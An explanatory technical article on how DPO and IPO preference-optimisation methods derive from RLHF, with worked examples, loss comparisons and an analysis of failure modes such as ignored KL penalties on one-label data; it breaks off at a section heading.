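# How DPO and IPO fail: offline preference optimisation, the causes of its failures, and game-theoretic remedies

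## What problem do DPO and IPO solve?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) train a language model on comparisons. A person marks which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and training shifts the model towards answers like the preferred one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train the first ChatGPT. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identified conditions under which DPO overfits its data and proposed IPO in response. Both methods learn from a fixed set of answer pairs, without a separate model to score answers.

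### How a language model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it produces a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y consisting of T tokens, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write this as a product over positions t from 1 to T:

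π(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, all tokens before yₜ)

The letter π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 1 in 38,000), so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so training can't make one answer more likely without making some others less likely, but this constraint doesn't determine which ones.

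Pretraining on web text sets these probabilities to predict the next token, so the resulting model continues text rather than specifically answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Before any further training, it continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then followed it with off-topic text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

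Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training with the same next-token objective, but compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. Each step raises the log-probability of the demonstrated answer. This quickly teaches the model the format of question and answer, but gives it no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people share. Developers may want a model to recognise the misconception, but they do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Good demonstrations also take a lot of work to write. Lambert notes that both people and AI judges find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, which is much of the reason for training on comparisons.

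### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The usual symbols are y_w (winner) for the chosen answer and y_l (loser) for the rejected one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of how to collect such pairs. It is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such a loosely defined task but means that two trained people disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

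Some interfaces let raters record how much better one answer is than the other. An early Anthropic project used an eight-step scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Like most projects, it reduced each rating to a win or loss before training, so the training data didn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

Collecting human comparisons often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for a serious effort, and most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training now use AI judges instead. In UltraFeedback, the first prominent dataset of this type, a strong model rated several answers to each prompt. A simple way to build pairs from such ratings is to match the top-rated answer with a randomly picked lower-rated one. AI judges tend to favour long answers and text that resembles their own output. In mathematics, a program can build pairs without a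 judge by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. In other pairs, "chosen" means only "better than the alternative shown", so both answers may be wrong.

People disagree, so theorists treat a preference as a probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference for y over y′ as the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks y. The dataset contains only individual raters' choices, not this probability. If 80% of people would pick y and the pair appears once, the dataset records a single choice, either y or y′.

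### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn wins and losses into something a model can maximise, most methods assume that each answer has a score. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons, ties scores to preferences as follows:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, which the RLHF literature calls the reward, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73% of comparisons. With no gap the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

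This assumption is convenient but strong. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the gaps add up, and the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences do not always fit this model.

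### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In the first stage, developers fit a reward model to the preference pairs. They take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the dataset. This is the Bradley-Terry formula turned into a loss. A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1 costs 0.31, and the same gap the wrong way round costs 1.31. In a test that held out groups of labellers, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied training data 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time. So the reward model generalised across people, but it remained a rough instrument.

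In the second stage, the language model itself trains against that score. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy π. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, a frozen model, normally a copy of the one training started from. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

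A larger β keeps the best policy closer to the reference model, at the expense of reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, and the reward is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. With no penalty, the best policy always gives A. It gives A more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1, 88% when β is 0.5, and 62% when β is 2.

The objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, even towards a better answer such as A, mainly because the reward is an estimate. The reward model's training pairs cover a limited range of answers, and a high score for an answer quite unlike them may be an error. A policy trained hard enough against the score will find such errors. Further training then improves the objective while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to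 limit this. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps answers varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in the whole procedure. The first is that scores for single answers can replace preferences between pairs. The second is that a reward model trained on collected answers will also correctly score the new answers the policy generates. The KL penalty guards against errors on new answers, but it does not help with preferences that scores cannot represent.

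### Why drop the reward model and the sampling loop?

RLHF worked, but it was hard to run. In OpenAI's 2022 evaluation, labellers preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained without it.

An answer is a sequence of discrete choices, so developers cannot differentiate the expected reward directly and instead use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating text during training is slow. The standard set-up also uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value function that predicts the expected reward. Ouyang and colleagues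 chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Raheja and Pochhi describe PPO as notoriously unstable and dependent on careful tuning.

DPO and IPO remove the reward model and the sampling loop, so training looks much like supervised fine-tuning. The training code needs the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to answers already in the dataset, and it can compute the reference model's probabilities once, in advance, and store them. Lambert considers the lower barrier to entry the most important effect of DPO and its relatives, which use less computing power and are easier to write from scratch and get working.

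The drawback is that training becomes offline. Offline data are fixed before training begins, whereas on-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, as in the PPO loop. Strictly, the two terms describe different things, and Zhao and colleagues use "on-policy" for whose answers drive the update and "offline" for whether the dataset stays fixed. Developers often use "on-policy" more loosely, for preference data whose answers come from an earlier checkpoint or a closely related model.

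The distinction matters even when the data start out well matched. In the standard version of DPO, both answers in each pair come from the reference model. Training starts from that same model, so the pairs are at first a fair sample of what the policy would write. After thousands of updates the policy has changed, but training still uses the same pairs. In practice the match is often poor from the start, because developers reuse public datasets. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations whose final answers came from an unknown language model. To narrow the mismatch, they made a reference model by fine-tuning an open model on the chosen answers.

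### The promise

DPO replaces the reward model in the preference loss with the policy itself. Rafailov and colleagues claim that the policy that minimises this new loss also maximises the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty. One supervised loss on a fixed dataset would then replace both reward modelling and reinforcement learning. IPO also uses fixed pairs and a reference model, but it optimises preference probabilities directly, without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

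As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues restate the equivalence theorem, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward-model loss yields the optimal reward. The theorem covers only the optima, not where a finite training run on a finite set of pairs ends up.

The original experiments were encouraging, though small by present standards, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. The dialogue result is weaker evidence about RLHF because the only PPO model available for that test did no better than an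 untrained baseline. The comparison instead used a substitute for PPO, which sampled 128 answers and kept the one with the highest reward.

Rafailov and colleagues left two questions open themselves. They did not know how well DPO would generalise beyond its data compared with an explicit reward model, and they wondered whether a slight late dip in their dialogue results was over-optimisation. DPO went on to become a standard tool, and remains one, although Lambert's reading of later comparisons puts it slightly behind reinforcement learning. The claim to test is the strong one from 2023: the same optimum as RLHF, from one supervised loss. Researchers have since reported several distinct failures:

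- The KL penalty loses its force when the preferences in the data look certain.
- Chosen answers become less likely during training.
- Probability moves to answers that the data never covered.
- Answer quality falls while the training loss keeps improving.
- The worse answer stays on top even though the loss is low.
- Training aims at a questionable target when people disagree or their preferences form cycles.

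## How do the two methods turn preference pairs into a loss?

The claim that DPO reaches RLHF's optimum with one supervised loss rests on about a page of algebra. The algebra starts from the objective of RLHF's second stage, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward, this objective has an exact solution that one can write down without running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this known result to show that every policy is the best one for some reward. A developer can therefore fit that reward to preference pairs by adjusting the policy itself.

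### The best policy for a given reward

Both parts of the objective are averages over answers that the policy π generates, so they fit under one average:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, where the denominator becomes π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). These products are positive, but they don't add up to one across answers. Their total is

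Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the single best policy.

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 0.5 multiplies answer A's probability by e², about 7.4, and leaves B's unchanged. After rescaling, A's probability is 7.4/8.4, the 88% given earlier.

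For any two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) drops out of the ratio of their probabilities. What remains is the form that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use:

log(π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x)) = log(π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β

The best policy keeps the reference model's log-odds between the two answers and adds the reward difference divided by β.

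Nobody can use the formula for π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible strings of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore uses sampling and gradual updates, even though the formula for the solution is known.

### From the policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

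r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely than under the reference model and negative for answers it has made less likely. The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this term.

The second term still contains the intractable sum, but it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore removes β log Z(x) completely. (It would not cancel if raters compared answers to different prompts.) It helps to name what is left. Call

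h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

the log-ratio gap. The margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, is β·h. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(β·h) when π is the optimal policy. DPO treats this as a prediction for any policy and trains the policy to predict the recorded choices well:

DPO loss = −log σ(β·h), averaged over the dataset

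This is the reward-model loss from RLHF's first stage with the margin in place of the reward difference.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that discarding Z(x) doesn't limit which rewards DPO can represent, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Each family of interchangeable rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

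In code the loss takes only a few lines. The original experiments used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

### What one DPO update does

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for a single pair is

−β · σ(−β·h) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The square bracket contains two directions in parameter space, one that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and one that raises that of the rejected answer. A training step moves along the first and against the second. The two directions can overlap because both answers pass through the same network. This overlap matters when training makes the chosen answer less likely.

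The factor σ(−β·h) sets the size of the step. It is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong outcome, a win for the rejected answer. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the gap is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the model orders wrongly, with a margin β·h of −2, has a weight of 0.88, and a pair with a margin of +2 has a weight of 0.12. Training therefore focuses on pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. However, a mislabelled pair gets the same large weight as a pair that the model has yet to learn, because the two look the same.

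An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two answers in this factor, which would give the most weight to pairs the model already orders correctly. The main text gives the correct factor, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) derives the same one.

### A more general objective

The DPO derivation takes rewards as its starting point. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from preference probabilities instead and ask what RLHF and DPO maximise when one writes it in those terms. Their general objective is

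maximise E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the policy being trained generates y, and a fixed distribution μ generates the rival answer y′. In practice μ stands for whatever produced the answers in the dataset. The function Ψ converts a probability of winning into a payoff, and the only condition on it is that it never decreases. The same algebra as before gives the optimum:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))]/β)

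where the average runs over rivals y′ from μ, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one".

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ equal the difference in their rewards, so the payoff for y against y′ is r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Averaging over rivals gives r(x, y) minus the rivals' average reward. That average does not depend on y, so it does not affect which policy is best. The objective is therefore equivalent to the RLHF objective, which has the same optimum as DPO.

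This rewriting shows that RLHF and DPO measure improvement in log-odds. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.81, so the same ten-point gain counts about twice as much for an answer that already wins most of the time. The log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches one, which is why DPO has trouble with near-certain preferences.

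The simplest alternative is to leave the probability unchanged by setting Ψ(q) = q. Identity preference optimisation takes its name from this identity function. The objective becomes the policy's win rate against μ minus the KL penalty. One can still read it as RLHF, with an answer's win rate against μ as its reward. That reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it is defined whether or not the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model.

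Changing Ψ also changes how the rival answers affect the optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that IPO's optimum is an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model, and that the last two have separate roles. Suppose answers A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. If nearly all rivals are C, A wins 88% of the time and B 73%, a difference of 15 points. If the rivals are A and B in equal parts (counting an answer against itself as a draw), A wins 62% and B 38%, a difference of 23 points. IPO's optimum therefore separates A from B by more in the second case, even though the underlying preferences are the same. With log-odds as Ψ, the difference is 1 in both cases.

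### How IPO avoids estimating win rates

A developer could now train a model to estimate win rates and run reinforcement learning against it, but that would bring back both of the stages DPO removed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead look for a loss on pairs. For two answers y and y′, their formula for the optimum implies

h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β

where h(y, y′) is the log-ratio gap between the two answers and w(y) is the win rate of y against μ. The optimal policy satisfies this equation for every pair, so one could find it by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides.

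No dataset contains w(y). Estimating it would take many comparisons of the same answer with different other answers, and a typical dataset has only one per answer. The solution is to replace the whole difference w(y) − w(y′) with the recorded label I, which is 1 if the rater picked y and 0 if the rater picked y′. This works over the dataset as a whole, even though the label's average for an individual pair differs from the quantity it replaces.

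To see why, write a(y) for log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), so that h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). When the square is expanded, the only term that depends on both the policy and the preferences is the average of the product of h and the target. With the true win rates, this average is E[(2w(y) − 1) · a(y)], because y and y′ are drawn independently from μ and w averages one half over μ. With the label, a(y) is multiplied on average by w(y), the chance that y wins, and −a(y′) by 1 − w(y′), the chance that y′ loses. Since y and y′ come from the same distribution, these again add up to E[(2w(y) − 1) · a(y)]. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant, and the same policy minimises both.

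Each recorded choice can enter the loss in either order, once as a win for y_w with label 1 and once as a loss for y_l with label 0. Using both orders reduces the noise. The average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

and since the last term is a constant, what remains is

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))², averaged over the dataset

The published version has an extra factor of β in front, which doesn't move the minimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the result as a regression towards a constant margin over the reference model's log-ratio. Every pair has the same target, 1/(2β), however strong the preference. Differences in strength affect the loss only through repeated and conflicting labels. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, and A and B are the only answers, then a fifth of the labels have the target −1/(2β)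 instead, and the loss is lowest when the gap equals the average target, 0.6/(2β), or 0.3/β. The win-rate formula gives the same figure, because A wins 65% of the time against an even mix of A and B, and B wins 35%.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) gives a shorter derivation of IPO that shows how close it is to DPO. It treats reward modelling as a classification problem in which the difference between two responses' rewards predicts which one wins. Many loss functions can train such a classifier. Using the logistic loss and then substituting the implicit reward gives DPO, and doing the same with a squared loss gives IPO. The reward that minimises the squared loss is the win rate against μ, up to a constant, with no assumption about where the preferences come from.

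### One pair through both losses

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −40, which makes the rejected answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely. With β = 0.1, IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is 5.

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the gap is zero and DPO's loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69, for any pair of answers. Suppose that after some training the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −41 and the rejected answer −44. The chosen answer has gained 1 and the rejected answer has lost 4, so the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.4, the gap is 5 and the margin is 0.5. DPO's loss has fallen to 0.47 and IPO's to zero. The policy now favours the chosen answer by a factor of e³, about 20.

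If training continues until the rejected answer reaches −59, the gap is 20. DPO's loss has fallen to 0.13 and would fall further if the gap grew. IPO's loss has risen well above its starting value, and its gradient now acts to reduce the gap.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) writes both losses as functions of the margin z = β·h, which puts them on a comparable scale. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) and the IPO loss is (z − 0.5)². Where the slope is negative, a larger margin lowers the loss, so training increases the margin.

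| Log-ratio gap (β = 0.1) | Margin | DPO loss | DPO slope | IPO loss | IPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.25 | +1.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | −0.12 | 2.25 | +3.0 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 20.25 | +9.0 |

The slope of DPO's loss shrinks towards zero as the gap grows but never changes sign, so on a single pair a larger gap always lowers the loss. Only an opposing label, or the effect of other pairs on the same parameters, can limit the gap. The slope of IPO's loss changes sign at the target, so widening the gap beyond that point raises the loss, and the slope gets steeper as the overshoot grows.

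Early in training, while the gap is still close to zero, DPO acts roughly like IPO with a quarter of the β. Tang and colleagues expand both losses around a gap of zero and find that each has a term that rewards a larger gap and a term that penalises its square. DPO's expansion is lowest at a margin of 2, four times IPO's target.

The same value of β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model in DPO than in IPO. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both the same probability, IPO's optimum has a gap of 3 and gives A about 95% of the probability. DPO's optimum has a gap of 13.9, which makes A about a million times as likely as B. In a summarisation experiment judged by a large model, Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss did best with β near 1, while most of the other losses they tried did best nearer 10. Their version of IPO has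 a target of 1/β instead of 1/(2β), so a β copied from one codebase to another may have a different effect.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that both losses depend on the policy only through the log-ratio gap. Training therefore moves the policy away from the reference model even on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. The gap there starts at zero, and for almost any set of recorded choices, moving it away from zero can lower both losses. The losses also don't depend on the individual probabilities, provided the gap is the same. In the worked pair, a policy with log-probabilities of −45 for the chosen answer and −48 for the rejected one has a gap of 5, as does the policy with −41 and −44. Both losses are the same for these two policies, even though the first makes the chosen answer 20 times less likely than it was under the reference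 model.

### What the derivations assume

DPO, unlike IPO, needs to assume that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even without this assumption, as long as some finite reward fits the data best, because both methods end up with that reward. But the reward may then not match what people prefer, since no set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences. How much this matters depends on what DPO and IPO aim at when people disagree or preferences form cycles.

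The formula for π* gives the best of all possible distributions over answers, and both derivations assume that the model can express any such distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a policy class tabular, as if the model stored a separate adjustable number for every combination of prompt and answer. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations, so changing one answer's probability changes others. When the model can't express the true reward, DPO fits the nearest one it can express, and which one is nearest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. This is one reason why a model with a low loss can still rank the worse answer above the better one.

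Yang and colleagues argue that the derivation has a further unstated condition, that the RLHF-optimal policy must favour the answer people prefer. The algebra doesn't use this condition, since substituting policy for reward is valid whichever answer the optimum favours. But the condition can fail: if the reference model's log-odds for the worse answer exceed the true reward difference divided by β, the optimum that RLHF and DPO share still favours the worse answer. In the worked pair this happens whenever the true reward difference is below 0.2. Unlike in the earlier case where the worse answer stayed more likely, more expressive models would not help here.

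The derivations of DPO and IPO require preferences over all the answers the reference model might give, but a real dataset has only two answers, or a handful, per prompt. DPO's equivalence proof also requires the reference probability of every answer to be above zero, which language models formally satisfy because they give every token at least a tiny probability. IPO's optimum is unique only if the sampling distribution and the reference model give positive probability to the same answers; otherwise many different policies minimise the loss equally well. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine what happens to answers the data never covered.

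IPO also requires the two answers in each pair to be independent draws from the same distribution, because replacing win rates with single labels relies on this. Many datasets break this rule by design, for example by pairing the top-rated of several answers with a randomly picked worse one. The IPO loss can still be computed on such data, but the policy that minimises it is no longer the one with the best penalised win rate against μ.

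The proof that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes exact minimisation, but practical training stops well short of the optimum. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the two methods can have different optima once anything restricts the policy, including early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They tested this on a toy problem with three answers, adding the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two solutions were practically identical without the penalty and moved considerably apart as it grew. The problem is much simpler than training a language model, but the test isolates the penalty as the cause because the proof's other assumptions held.

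The path that training takes to the minimum also matters. Tang and colleagues show that DPO and IPO penalise movement away from the reference model on the answers in the dataset, while the true KL penalty applies to the answers that the policy generates. Both penalties are lowest when the policy equals the reference model, but elsewhere one can fall while the other doesn't. Training can make the preferred answer less likely largely because of how gradient steps change individual probabilities along this path.

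Exact minimisation may also be undesirable for DPO. If each pair appears once with one label, and the policy can satisfy all the labels together, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap. If it could be minimised exactly, β would have no influence on the resulting policy.

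## Why does DPO ignore its own penalty when the data look certain, and does IPO repair this?

The coefficient β should control how far a DPO-trained policy moves from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that it fails to do so when one answer always beats another. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win with probability 1 requires an infinite score difference. DPO's optimum divides that difference by β, but it stays infinite whatever β is. The optimum therefore gives the losing answer zero probability, even if β is very large and the reference model made that answer likely.

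DPO's optimum changes abruptly when the preference becomes unanimous. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that a logistic loss such as DPO's is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference. The log-odds are 1.4 for an 80% preference, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. If the reference model makes two answers equally likely and the penalty is strong (β = 10), DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer 53% of the probability when 80% of raters prefer it, 61% when 99% do and 67% when 99.9% do. When every rater prefers it, the optimum gives it 100%.

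### Why ordinary data look certain

Few real preferences are unanimous, but a typical dataset has one label per pair, and a single label always looks unanimous. If 80% of people prefer answer A, the label will still favour the other answer in a fifth of cases, and DPO's optimum will then give zero probability to the answer that most people prefer. Adding raters helps slowly, because with the same 80% preference, three raters will all agree 52% of the time and five raters 33% of the time.

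Hu and colleagues note that some public datasets have exactly this form, including Anthropic's dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also ran a toy experiment that helps isolate the cause. It compared three answers using true preference probabilities instead of single wins: a beats b 67% of the time, b beats c 75% of the time and a beats c 86% of the time. DPO then behaved as expected from its derivation. With a large β the policy stayed at the reference model, and with a tiny β it put all its probability on a. So β can work as intended under the logistic loss, as long as the data show some disagreement.

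β also affects real training runs, even on single labels. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained several sizes of one model family over a dense grid of settings and found that results depend strongly on both β and the learning rate. This is consistent with the theory, which describes the exact minimum of the loss. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining influence of the reference model to practical constraints on training, such as early stopping and weight decay.

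Early stopping has this effect because the weight on a pair's update shrinks almost exponentially as its margin grows. Under plain gradient descent on one pair, the margin therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and doubling a long run adds about 0.7 to it. The log-ratio gap is the margin divided by β, so a larger β still leaves a smaller gap when training stops. But the gap also depends on the amount of training, and more training on the same pairs gradually moves the policy further from the reference model.

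### Why RLHF suffers less

RLHF's reward model has the same infinite target, because its loss on a unanimous pair also keeps falling as the score gap widens. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem through underfitting, since developers regularise the reward model and this keeps its scores finite. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores that differ by 3. The second stage uses that fixed gap, so the best policy has a log-ratio gap of 3/β, which is 3 at β = 1 and 0.3 at β = 10. The KL penalty still constrains the policy because the reward gap is finite, even though the preference data are unanimous.

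DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit, because it fits the reward by training the policy. As Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge, developers can also stop DPO early, which leaves the implicit reward underfitted. The advantage of RLHF is that a developer can change β without changing how closely the reward model fits the data, while in DPO β affects both the strength of the penalty and the fit. This account of RLHF is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment comparing an underfitted reward model with a fully fitted one.

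### IPO on the same examples

IPO's payoff is a probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, so the target stays finite even when the preference is certain. With two equally likely answers and a unanimous preference, the winner has a win rate of 3/4 against an even mix of the two (it draws with itself and beats the other), and the loser has a win rate of 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the optimal log-ratio gap is 1/(2β) and the winner's probability is σ(1/(2β)). This gives 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, whereas DPO gives 1 in all three cases.

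Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues then trained small policies on sampled preferences. Each policy had three adjustable numbers, one per answer, and trained for 18,000 steps, with ten repetitions per setting. The first dataset has three entries: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. At β = 1, IPO's target for every pair is a gap of 0.5, but no policy can meet all three targets, because if a leads b by 0.5 and b leads c by 0.5, a leads c by 1. The total squared error is smallest when a leads b and b leads c by one third each. If the answers start with equal probabilities, a ends with about 0.45, b with 0.32 and c with 0.23. At β = 0.1 the leads are ten times larger and a gets 0.96.

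DPO has no such conflict between pairs. A wider gap lowers the loss on each pair, and all three losses approach zero as the probability of a approaches one. In the experiment, DPO ended with all the probability on a for every β tried.

Another experiment is meant to show the opposite case, in which DPO eliminates an answer that has never won, but the dataset as printed can't show this. Its two entries, a over b and b over a, cancel out, so both losses are lowest when a and b keep their original odds. A policy that starts uniform should therefore stay uniform, apart from sampling noise. The claim does hold on other data. If a and b beat each other once and each beats c once, DPO keeps a and b level and drives c's probability to zero at any β, while IPO leaves c with 23% at β = 1 and 32% at β = 10. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this failure to be the more common one in practice. When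 a dataset has one comparison per prompt, every rejected answer has no wins.

Their last toy example has four answers. One, an all-round winner, beats each of the others 75% of the time. Another, a specialist, beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO picks the all-round winner and DPO picks the specialist, and they attribute this to the 99% result. But if every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is 69% for the all-round winner and 50% for the specialist (counting each answer's comparison with itself as 50%). DPO's exact optimum should therefore also favour the all-round winner, so the reported difference probably has another cause, such as uneven sampling.

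The first example still shows that, at the exact minimum, β controls IPO's policy on data where it does not affect DPO's.

### When the label is wrong

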